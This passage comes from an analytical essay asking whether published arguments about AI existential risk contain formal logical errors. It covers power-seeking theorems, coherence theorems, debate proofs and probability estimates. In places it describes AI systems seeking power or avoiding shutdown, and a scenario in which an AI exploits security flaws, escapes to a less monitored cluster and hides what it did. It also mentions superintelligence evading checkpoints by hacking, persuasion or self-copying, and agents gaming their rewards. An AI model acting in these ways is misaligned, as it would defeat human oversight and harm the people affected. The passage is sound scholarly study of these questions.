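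A test for circularity would wrongly flag this reconstruction. One premise the language models supplied, that arguments for existential risk from AI are unfounded speculation, is almost identical to the conclusion. But this premise appears to be an intermediate step, since the conclusion still follows from the others without it.

Whether the scenario Andreessen attacks is contradictory depends on what "blindly literal" means. Let Understands(s) mean that system s can work out what people meant by an instruction, and let Follows(s) mean that s does what they meant. Suppose everyone agrees that Understands(s) would be true of any system able to destroy the world.

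| Reading of the scenario | In symbols | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The system can't work out what people meant | Understands(s) ∧ ¬Understands(s) | A contradiction |
| The system knows what people meant and does something else | Understands(s) ∧ ¬Follows(s) | Consistent |
| The same, with the added premise that any system that understands an instruction follows it | Understands(s) ∧ ¬Follows(s) ∧ ∀x (Understands(x) → Follows(x)) | A contradiction |

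The standard reply to Andreessen's charge is the middle reading, that understanding an instruction is different from being motivated to follow it. A tax adviser may know exactly what the legislators intended and still exploit the wording of the law. Dung made a similar point about a superintelligence that writes excellent ethics papers but doesn't care about their conclusions. A bug can also affect what a system pursues without making the system any worse at pursuing it.

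The reply is convincing for scenarios in which a capable system has the wrong goal, but not for those that depend on the system misreading its instructions. Loosemore made this sort of objection in 2014, years before Andreessen, and called the scenarios "logically incoherent". He was describing a system so bad at handling context that it could tolerate glaring contradictions in its own reasoning. Such a weakness would presumably affect everything else the system did, including any plan to overpower people.

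But this is a point about engineering, and "incoherent" seems to be the wrong word for it. A system with a contradictory description is impossible, not merely implausible. Yet in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a version of the essay for an online forum, Loosemore predicts that the system would notice the incoherence in its design and modify itself, probably becoming safer. An impossible system couldn't do this, because it couldn't exist. Loosemore's objection makes more sense if the system holds contradictory beliefs, as people often do, since "the system believes p and also believes not-p" is a consistent description. But the system still might not resolve the conflict in people's favour, because, on Häggström's view, it would judge any change by the goal it already has.

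A reader of Loosemore's essay objected that the scenarios only illustrate a broader claim, that there will be many ways for an AI system to go wrong and people can't guard against all of them by imagining exotic disasters in advance. On that view, finding a contradiction in the dopamine drip story would remove one example without refuting the claim. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument, which Koçak and colleagues set beside Andreessen's, doesn't involve a blindly literal system. In it, an AI system finds security flaws, escapes to a computing cluster with less oversight and hides what it has done.

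A consistency test will therefore find the alleged contradiction only if the translator reads literalness as a failure to understand, or adds the premise that understanding leads to obedience. The test can't show whether that premise is true of future AI systems, so the dispute counts as "not caught". It isn't a formal error under either coding rule, because Andreessen and Loosemore object that the scenarios are inconsistent, not that the conclusion fails to follow.

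## Correct theorems that prove less than is claimed

Some arguments about AI rest on a theorem. Readers can check its proof with a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. But the theorem is about mathematical objects, so a conclusion about AI systems also needs premises that connect those systems to the objects. These premises are easy to leave out when the mathematics is hard and the connection looks obvious.

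### A fork with four endings

The best-known theorems of this kind are about power-seeking. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked whether highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power, or whether people expect this only because they imagine machines as humans. Their theorems are about Markov decision processes, simplified environments with a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, which determines the chance of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

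Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to shutdown, where the agent stays forever. The right path leads to a junction, from which the agent can move to any of three end states, A, B or C. It then stays in the state it chose. The agent cares about its average reward over a very long time, so only the end state matters.

Now let the reward for each end state be a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and the optimal policy goes right unless shutdown has it. So

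P(going right is optimal) = 3/4.

Turner's online introduction to the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, uses a smaller version of this game. The agent can eat candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. If the agent cares a lot about the future, waiting is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. If it cares only about the next step, waiting is optimal for half of them, because it compares only the reward for candy with the reward for waiting.

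The paper defines the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

γ measures how patient the agent is, from 0 to 1. V* is the most reward the agent can expect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. For a very patient agent in our example, power is the average value of the best end state within reach. The average maximum of n random numbers between 0 and 1 is n/(n + 1), so shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the junction 3/4.

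The optimal choice is not always the more powerful one, so the result isn't true by definition. In an example from the paper, one route leads to three end states and a shorter route leads to two of them. The longer route has more power (3/4 versus 2/3), but it is optimal only a third of the time, when the best end state is the one that only it can reach.

### What "most" means

The published theorems don't require random rewards. They start from any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 10 and A, B and C have rewards of 3, 2 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the end states. The 10 goes to shutdown in six of them and to A, B or C in the other 18. So most rearrangements favour going right, even though the original reward function favours shutdown.

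Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the rearrangements. They prove that if the larger branch contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, and some further conditions hold, the larger branch gets at least as many votes as the smaller one. They apply a similar result to the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive keeps thousands of others reachable. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although they note that most of these functions do not resemble the game's own scoring.

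A forecast about real AI systems needs several more premises:

1. The system's situation has the right shape, with shutdown as a single state and many alternatives to it.
2. The system acts optimally, or close to it.
3. Training is about equally likely to produce any rearrangement of the rewards.
4. To keep its options open, the system has to take power away from people.

Without the third premise, the argument has an easy countermodel. Suppose developers want a system to prefer shutdown, and their training succeeds 90% of the time. Then going right is optimal only 10% of the time. The theorem still holds, because going right is optimal under 18 of the 24 rearrangements, but training rarely produces any of those 18.

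Turner and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps. They say that learned policies are rarely optimal and, in a footnote, that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice. They also note that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though designers may find it hard to avoid reward functions that encourage harmful power-seeking. They write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower other agents, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. But they conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they expect their main conclusions to hold beyond optimal policies.

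### Dreamland

Thorstad thinks the theorems support the wrong step of the argument from power-seeking. The argument depends on the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue some goal so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. A theorem about avoiding shutdown helps mainly with a later step, rebutting the objection that we could simply switch off a system that was trying to take over. It doesn't show that a system would try to take over.

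The paper's definition of power doesn't close this gap. It says an agent has power if it is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save the whales or benefit humanity will seek power too. Thorstad adds that even a strong preference for keeping options open need not threaten people. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might remove options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

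In his most original objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. Suppose the left path in our example now leads to nine Dreamland end states instead of one shutdown state. With random rewards, the best of the 12 end states is in Dreamland with probability 9/12, so the agent goes left three times in four. This change reverses the odds, although very little has changed from a human point of view.

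A defender of the theorems could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could remove the danger by offering it to them. Or the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the Dreamland states are all much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it abandons the assumption that each state has an independent chance of being best, which the conclusion about shutdown depended on. As with other counting arguments, the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities.

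The defender could reply that outcomes in the outside world differ from one another much more than counting one sheep differs from counting another, so the outside world may be more likely to contain whatever an agent wants most. This is plausible, but it is a claim about what AI systems will value, and the theorem doesn't prove it.

Thorstad's last objection is that counting the rearrangements that lead to bad behavior doesn't show how likely that behavior is. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 rearrangements of these values, 18 make one of the crimes the best option. This doesn't mean he was lucky to end up law-abiding, because nothing in his upbringing was at all likely to shuffle his values like this. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the number of bad rearrangements without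 making him any more dangerous.

This is a good reason not to treat all the rearrangements as equally likely, but a weaker reason to expect safe values, because people who worry about AI often doubt that training instils values as reliably as a human upbringing does. Thorstad thinks a superintelligence would need far less than perfect training to conclude that shutting itself down would be better than disempowering humanity. But as Dung pointed out about moral reasoning, a system could reach that conclusion without caring about it.

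There are other ways to argue that training will produce harmful goals. Thorstad discusses an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when it was put somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of error that would lead an agent to disempower humanity. Whoever is right, this evidence comes from training, not from the power-seeking theorems.

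### Turner's second thoughts

Turner has corrected his own reading of the mathematics more than once. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he withdrew a claim that his early results showed that agents tend to seek control over the future. One of the relationships he had proved was "a bit tautological", because both sides of the equation implicitly depended on the same variable. A proof assistant would not have caught this, because a tautology is a valid theorem.

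A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption of optimality. It examines decision-making procedures with an adjustable setting, such as a goal, and how easily changing that setting redirects them from one outcome to another. At the fork, an agent can favor the right without being optimal. Suppose it always heads for the second-best end state. With random rewards, each end state is equally likely to be second best, so the agent still goes right three times in four. An agent that picks an end state at random does the same.

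This is an improvement because it greatly weakens the second of the four premises. But the third premise remains, because the results still count settings without showing which ones training would produce.

In May 2023 Turner added a note to his online introduction, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems, and called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". His main reason, which also underlies his complaint about the word "reward", was that a trained system need not have reward as its goal, so a theorem about what most reward functions favour may not describe the system's goals.

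In the same essay, Turner lists several AI dangers that still worry him, including systems that people turn into agents and direct at large projects. A reader asked about training a system for a very long time on rewards for outcomes, until it learned to pursue goals in a wide variety of circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, though he didn't think it would obviously lead to disaster.

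*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* formalizes the question more abstractly and reaches a more favourable verdict. It finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but adds that the claim may not predict much. I. J. Good's successors could reasonably rely on this limited claim. The theorems make precise why agents with many different goals would have a reason to keep their options open, and anyone with independent grounds for expecting AI systems to have such goals can use the theorems.

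The theorem is correct. Inferring "AI systems will probably seek power" from "most reward functions favour keeping options open", with no connecting premise, is an error "caught by form", and the system with a 90% chance of preferring shutdown is a countermodel. The paper has no formal error under strict coding, because it states the connecting premise as an expectation that its conclusions will generalize, but it has one under lenient coding, because Thorstad says in print that the claim about disempowerment does not follow. The claim that training produces the relevant goals is a disputed premise, so it is "not caught".

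### Theorems about coherence

Arguments about power-seeking often assume that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, which is the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Thorstad doubts that this assumption is obvious. People who make it often appeal to "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that any other kind of agent can be exploited.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that papers and online posts have often cited theorems that do not exist. These supposed theorems state that an agent is liable to pursue a strategy that is worse than another available one unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley argues that authors would have discovered the mistake if they had tried to say exactly which theorems they meant.

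The most famous candidate is the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It proves that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. One condition is completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Exploitation isn't part of the theorem, so the popular version needs the added premise that an agent which violates any of the conditions can be exploited.

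Suppose a traveller prefers a trip to Rome with breakfast to one without, but has no preference between a trip to Oslo and either Rome trip. No set of numbers can represent these preferences, because Oslo would need the same number as each Rome trip, and the two Rome trips need different numbers. So the traveller's preferences are incomplete.

A dishonest travel agent might try to exploit this gap. The traveller starts with a trip to Rome with breakfast, swaps it for a trip to Oslo, and then swaps Oslo for Rome without breakfast. Neither swap goes against a preference, but the traveller ends up with something worse than they started with. They can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already given up. They would then refuse the second swap and go to Oslo. A traveller who follows this rule is a countermodel to the popular version of the theorem, at least if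 they are always free to refuse a swap.

In this series of swaps, a traveller who follows this rule behaves like someone who ranks Oslo first, and so can still be represented as maximising expected utility. On another day, the same traveller might refuse to give up Rome. Whether they count as an expected-utility maximiser therefore depends on whether "can be represented" refers to their preferences or only to what they did on one occasion.

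Several readers of Thornley's essay defended the theorems. One called the title plainly wrong because the cited theorems are real and apply to agents that are coherent in a certain sense. This reader thought Thornley needed a stronger argument against completeness and against other ways of showing that incoherent agents can lose out. Another preferred a looser definition, on which a coherence theorem says that agents who avoid defeating their own purposes in some specified way must be consistent in some specified way. There are plenty of coherence theorems under that definition.

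Defenders also pointed to theorems other than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, such as the complete class theorem from statistics, which does deal with strategies that are worse than an alternative. Roughly, it shows that any strategy without this fault either maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities or is close to a strategy that does. But it assumes that a number measures how bad each outcome is, which is much of what the coherence argument is supposed to establish. LessWrong's index of posts on the dispute, *Coherence Arguments*, includes a later post called "A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem".

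Thornley identifies a misreported theorem. The claim that "coherence theorems show" that agents must maximise expected utility or be exploited is a false statement about mathematics, even under the looser definition. Once that statement is corrected, the argument still needs the premise that agents which violate one of the conditions can be exploited. The traveller example gives a reason to doubt that premise, at least for completeness.

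The misreport is "caught with help", because someone first has to find the cited theorem and write down what it states. A prover can then show that the popular version doesn't follow from it. The question of whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences is "not caught". Under lenient coding, the argument contains a formal error, since Thornley's objection is that the cited theorems don't support the conclusion. Under strict coding, the answer depends on whether the text defends the missing premise, for instance by explaining how to exploit an agent that breaks each condition. Merely citing "coherence theorems" doesn't count as a defense.

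Even if the popular version were true, it would not show that AI systems will have goals of a worrying kind. A robot that spins in circles forever maximises the expected value of a utility function that gives 1 to every history in which it always spins and 0 to every other history. The AI researcher Rohin Shah had argued that coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021) disagreed in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, but she defended only a pressure towards such behaviour, which is harder to refute with an example like the spinning robot.

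### A proof that learning is intractable

In the cases so far, critics accept the mathematics, but a critic of a 2024 proof objects to one of its assumptions. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that creating human-like AI by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish.

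The claim is about a learner that has to learn to behave like humans from examples of situations and how humans behave in them. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof is about a different problem. The criticised paper's abstract and introduction refer to a distribution of situations and behaviours, but the proof in its appendix allows any distribution that a program can sample from quickly.

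That is a much larger class, and some of its members are very hard to learn. Suppose each "situation" is a message encrypted with a secure cipher and each "behaviour" is the original text. A program can produce such pairs quickly by choosing a text and encrypting it. A learner that could pick up the pattern from examples would have broken the cipher. So no practical method can learn everything, but it doesn't follow that human behaviour is as hard to learn as a cipher.

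Let L stand for a fast learning method and D for a distribution. On Guerzhoy's reading, the proof supports at most

¬∃L ∀D (Samplable(D) → Learns(L, D)),

or "no fast method learns every distribution that a program can sample quickly". The paper announced something closer to

¬∃L ∀D (Human(D) → Learns(L, D)),

or "no fast method learns every distribution of human behaviour". For a countermodel, imagine a method that learns all human behaviour but can't break ciphers. The gap is similar to the one between Rice's theorem and claims about a particular AI system.

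Formalizing the proof would expose this gap, because a proof assistant requires the author to declare what D is. Suppose the author declares that D has the property Human and leaves that property undefined. Proofs of intractability usually turn each instance of a problem already known to be hard into an instance of the new problem, which here means building a distribution out of the hard problem. The author would then have to prove that this distribution has the property Human, and could not do so because the property is undefined. If the author instead declared that D was any samplable distribution, the proof might succeed, but the theorem's statement would visibly be about all such distributions.

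The error is "caught by form" if the formal version keeps the introduction's description of D. If the formal version uses the appendix's description, someone has to compare the theorem with the paper's prose, so the error is "caught with help". If Guerzhoy is right that nothing in the paper connects the two descriptions, this is a formal error under both coding rules.

Guerzhoy thinks there are fundamental barriers to proving human-like AI impossible in this way, but he doesn't claim to have proved the opposite. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-like AI to be inevitable.

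### A machine-checked theorem about debate

At least one theoretical result in AI safety has a proof checked in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) announced the proof, which is of a theorem about debate. In a debate protocol, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who couldn't easily work out the answer alone decides between them. Irving called the theorem fairly simple and the paper it came from "just a baby step", but the formalization set up definitions that later results could use.

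The theorem gives the protocol a "completeness" and a "soundness" of 3/5. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether these were marks out of five. Irving explained that they were probabilities of success and only needed to be above 1/2. That is enough because the judge can repeat the debate and go with the majority. If each debate independently has a 3/5 chance of reaching the right answer, the majority of 101 debates will be right about 98% of the time.

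When Buzzard asked his question, Lean had already verified that the theorem followed from the definitions. A reader still had to work out what the theorem meant, and Irving said he should probably tidy up its statement. Anyone using the result to argue that debate would make a real AI system safe would also have to show that human judges resemble the judge in the definitions. Lean's check does not cover that premise, so it is "not caught".

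## A count of published mistakes

None of the works discussed so far counts the formal errors in AI risk arguments. Koçak and colleagues come closest, because they reconstructed the reasoning behind nearly 2,000 conclusions about AI, but they decline to judge whether that reasoning is correct. The two tallies below are therefore new. The first covers one critic's whole list of objections, and the second covers the cases from the last four sections plus nine other cases. Both count alleged mistakes, so they include objections even where the critic is wrong.

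### One critic's whole list

Anyone who picks cases by hand can steer the result. Grace's 2022 counterarguments avoid this problem because they are a complete list written for another purpose. They respond to her own outline of the basic case for existential risk. Its first claim is that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed, its second is that such systems will probably want terrible outcomes, and its third is that if most of them have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

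She calls her sixteen objections "gaps" and allows that people may be able to fill some of them.

| Claim | Objection | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Goal-directed" may change its meaning between steps | With help |
| 1 | The pressures towards goal-directedness may be too weak | Not caught |
| 2 | Slightly wrong values may not be catastrophic | Not caught |
| 2 | AI values may end up close to human ones | Not caught |
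| 2 | Human value may not be "fragile" | With help |
| 2 | AI systems may have only short-term goals | Not caught |
| 3 | Human success comes from shared knowledge more than individual intelligence | Not caught |
| 3 | Humans with AI tools may keep up with AI agents | Not caught |
| 3 | People may not trust AI agents with the work | Not caught |
| 3 | Some tasks leave little room to beat humans | Not caught |
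| 3 | Intelligence may not outweigh other advantages | Not caught |
| 3 | Taking over may cost more than it is worth | Not caught |
| 3 | AI systems may do too little thinking in total | Not caught |
| 3 | AI may improve too slowly for a sudden takeover | Not caught |
| 3 | Concepts such as "control" are vague | With help |
| All | The same argument would condemn corporations | Not caught |

The count is none caught by form, three caught with help and thirteen not caught.

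Most of the thirteen are about how the world works, which a prover can't judge. One common argument is that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent, so something more intelligent would dominate humans. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob owes his power to knowledge accumulated by other people and to institutions that help them cooperate. So a system somewhat smarter than one person shouldn't be able to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. But Grace also guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, in which case the objection may make little difference.

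The objection about fragility comes closest to alleging bad logic. Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile because leaving out one part of it could ruin the future. Without our dislike of boredom, for instance, the future might consist of one perfect moment repeated forever. In the basic case, "fragile" means that a system with values only similar to ours would create a worthless future. Grace replies that deleting a component is a large change and tells us little about small ones. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but image generators that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. If the two senses of "fragile" get separate symbols, a prover finds a countermodel in which deletions are disastrous and small shifts are harmless.

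Coding "control" as "caught with help" is generous, and a stricter coder could move it to "not caught". Grace notes that the argument seems to treat control as zero-sum, and using separate symbols for "AI systems gain control" and "humans lose control" would expose the missing premise. But she doesn't develop the point, and she guesses that the argument would still hold with clearer concepts.

The last objection on the list replaces "AI system" with "corporation" throughout the argument. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to end the world. A prover would accept both versions because they have the same form. Someone who rejects the conclusion about corporations must reject a premise about them, perhaps because corporations consist of humans who can rein them in. A defender of the original argument would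 then have to explain why the corresponding premise holds for AI. The substitution is a useful test of the premises, but its result depends on facts about corporations, so the item counts as "not caught". A coder who treated the substitution as an added test would class it as "caught with help".

The count of zero errors caught by form depends on how the steps are coded. Three of the objections are that the argument moves from "some" to "enough". There may be some pressure towards goal-directedness, but too little to matter. A feedback loop in AI research could be slow. Taking over the universe would help with almost any goal, including finding romance, but it would take so many resources that it makes sense for hardly any human goal. If a coder wrote these as bare steps, such as "there is a feedback loop, so intelligence will explode", a prover would find countermodels. It would also find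 one for the step from deleting a value to shifting one. The count would then be four caught by form, two caught with help and ten not caught. The main coding doesn't do this, because the outline presents these points only as reasons to expect their conclusions.

*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a second list, shows a similar pattern. It sorts sceptical positions into five groups: superintelligence won't arrive, it couldn't take over, it wouldn't want to, people will make it safe in time, or its takeover would be a good thing. Almost every entry denies a premise. The closest to a complaint about logic is the view that intelligence isn't a coherent concept. But this is weak confirmation, because the taxonomy mostly lists single claims that someone could reject while accepting the rest of the standard argument. An objection to the inference from one claim to another would have no obvious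 place in it.

### Goals and growth

The second tally needs some arguments that critics attack mainly on their premises. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is a borderline case. It moves from the claim that power is useful to the claim that AI systems will pursue it, a step Thorstad attacked with the bank example. Bostrom makes the step with the word "implying", which counts as no stronger than "therefore" under strict coding. But defenders of the step usually assume, as a bridging premise, that AI systems have goals and optimise for them, so the step is a formal error only under lenient coding.

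A related argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "misaligned". People will very probably deploy misaligned systems if the word covers any undesirable goal, such as caring slightly too much that humans drink green tea. Only a far worse mismatch would lead a system to disempower humanity. The argument therefore needs the premise that people will deploy systems misaligned in this stronger sense, which Thorstad thinks its defenders haven't shown. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked if it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. Its answer rejected the plan for sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that such systems understand what people want, but weak evidence about how a much more capable system would act.

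Other critics accept that AI systems might have dangerous goals but doubt that they will become powerful enough, fast enough. The singularity hypothesis is that self-improving AI will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. (The singularity claim that Müller and Cannon discuss is about human control, not growth.) Bostrom models the growth with an equation:

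rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. Suppose that effort is proportional to the system's intelligence, I, because the system does the work itself. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to I and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I², and intelligence approaches infinity in a finite time, which is 18 months in Bostrom's example. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the rate is constant and there is no explosion. All three derivations are correct, so checking them would not help anyone choose between them.

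Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the assumption that recalcitrance will fall. Bostrom supports that assumption by supposing that AI systems double in capacity every 18 months while the effort to improve them stays roughly constant, which he considers roughly in line with history. But the effort needed to keep computer chips improving at the same pace rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chip capacity is also a poor measure of intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold in fifty years, and few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent.

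He gives other reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. Bottlenecks also limit growth. If nine-tenths of a program's running time can shrink to almost nothing but the rest can't shrink at all, the program becomes at most ten times faster. These reasons are serious, but they are about rates, so a validity check couldn't show whether they are right. Evidence on AI progress since 2024 could strengthen or weaken them.

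In the same paper, Thorstad also makes two complaints about reasoning. The philosopher David Chalmers claims that a gain in intelligence *always* brings a matching gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. His support is a comparison of Alan Turing with an average human, in which a small difference in design ability led to a large difference in what they designed. Thorstad objects that a single observation from the early days of computing can't establish a claim about every later stage. He also accuses Chalmers of equivocating between intelligence and design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but worse at designing machines. The charge of equivocation belongs under "caught with help". The inference from the Turing comparison to the general claim counts as a formal error under lenient coding but not under strict coding, because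 Chalmers uses the word "seem" and presents the comparison as evidence.

The other complaint is that two of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance merely restate the hope of an intelligence explosion. One of these reasons is that a single clever programming insight might produce superintelligence. The complaint resembles a charge of circularity, so it counts as "caught with help" and isn't a formal error under either rule.

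### Six probabilities

"Likely", "probably" and "very likely" in the basic case conceal a further problem. If the first two mean 70% and the third means 90%, and each claim is a separate hurdle, the chance of clearing all three is only 44%. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, deals with this by giving a number to each of the six claims about power-seeking AI, on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The probability that all six hold is then

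P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, …, 5).

The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same claims to superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith (2023) compares their final answers with his own.

| Claim, given the earlier ones | Original estimate | Superforecasters |
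|---|---|---|
| Powerful, goal-directed AI is feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This scales to the disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
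| Product | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' median overall estimate is five times the product of the medians of their separate answers. A gap like this can arise even if nobody made an arithmetic error. Suppose three people judge two claims, and their answers are 40% and 90%, 90% and 40%, and 40% and 40%. The median for each claim is 40%, and 40% of 40% is 16%. But their individual products are 36%, 36% and 16%, and the median of those is 36%. Software could check whether one person's numbers are consistent, but the same check doesn't work on a group's medians.

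The usual criticism of such estimates is that they commit the multiple-stage fallacy. People find it hard to imagine that all the earlier claims have come true, so they give later claims too low a probability. For instance, someone who forgot to assume the first three claims might put the fourth at 30% instead of 65%, which would cut the product from 5% to about 2.4%. People may also be reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, so adding stages lowers the total. Six claims at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. A validity check would not catch this fallacy, because the mistake is in judging probabilities rather than in logic. Carlsmith tried to guard against the fallacy by restating the argument with three claims and again got about 5%, though he admits he was used to his earlier numbers by then.

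A check would catch the related mistake of treating the product as the total risk. If the six claims together lead to catastrophe, it doesn't follow that one false claim would prevent it. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. Carlsmith makes this point, calls the product a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

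His employer invited other people to review the draft, and their overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Nearly all of them used the same six-step structure, so its validity explains almost none of the disagreement.

### Three sceptical arguments

Arguments against alarm about AI should be checked in the same way. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed three that are common in the media in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They aimed to assess both validity and soundness, but almost all their objections are to premises.

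The Distraction Argument has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns the attention of companies and politicians to future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today. The conclusion follows by modus ponens, so a validity check would not catch the problems that Swoboda and colleagues see in the premises. They reply that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that California's governor signed laws on deepfakes while vetoing a bill on catastrophic risk. They also doubt that attention is zero-sum, though they concede that there may be some distraction.

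The Argument from Human Frailty starts from the claim that AI poses an existential risk only where people are careless, ignorant or malicious. It adds that we already have good reasons to reduce these failings, and concludes that there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that the first claim may be true of some risks but not all, since several research groups might each act sensibly and still create a danger between them. A defender could call their failure to coordinate another human frailty, but if every technological disaster counts as frailty, the claim is trivially true, and reducing frailty may itself require studying takeover scenarios. The argument thus seems to need a broad sense of "frailty" at the start and a narrow one at the end, which makes it "caught with help". It is a borderline case under lenient coding, but it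 doesn't count as a formal error because Swoboda and colleagues challenge the premises without denying that the conclusion follows from them.

The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints where people could stop it, such as the decisions whether to build it and whether to give it control of weapons. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could get round the later checkpoints by hacking, persuading people or copying itself. To stop it at the earliest checkpoint, people would have to recognise the danger and agree to stop development, but no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023.

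A prover would find another error in their reconstruction. The premise says that each checkpoint gives humans an opportunity to "prevent or mitigate" the risk, but the conclusion says that they can prevent it. In a countermodel, people can reduce the harm at every checkpoint but can never prevent it. The reconstruction introduced this error, since the popular versions of the argument plainly mean prevention. Steven Pinker's version is simply that we shouldn't build a malevolent, all-powerful computer. Deleting "or mitigate" would fix the error, but every objection to the argument would remain.

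### Twenty-one cases

The table lists these nine cases after the twelve from earlier sections. "Strict" and "lenient" show whether a case contains a formal error under each coding rule.

| Argument or scenario under criticism | Class | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Intelligence" in the argument that Müller and Cannon examine | With help | No | Yes |
| "Goal-directed" in the basic case for existential risk | With help | No | Yes |
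| "Reward" in Cotra's argument about an AI uprising | With help | No | Yes |
| Alfonseca and colleagues on containing a superintelligence | Not caught | No | Yes |
| Gumbau Mezquita on lasting certification | By form | Yes | Yes |
| The counting argument for scheming | Not caught | No | Yes |
| Häggström's assumption of stable goals | With help | No | No |
| Loosemore's alleged redefinition of "superintelligence" | With help | No | No |
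| AI that is brilliant but blindly literal | Not caught | No | No |
| Power-seeking theorems as evidence about real AI | Not caught | No | Yes |
| "Coherence theorems" as proof that AI will maximise utility | With help | Depends on the text | Yes |
| Van Rooij and colleagues on the intractability of human-like AI | By form | Yes | Yes |
| Bostrom's step from useful power to power-seeking | Not caught | No | Yes |
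| "Misaligned" in the argument for disempowerment | With help | No | No |
| Growth assumptions of the singularity hypothesis | Not caught | No | No |
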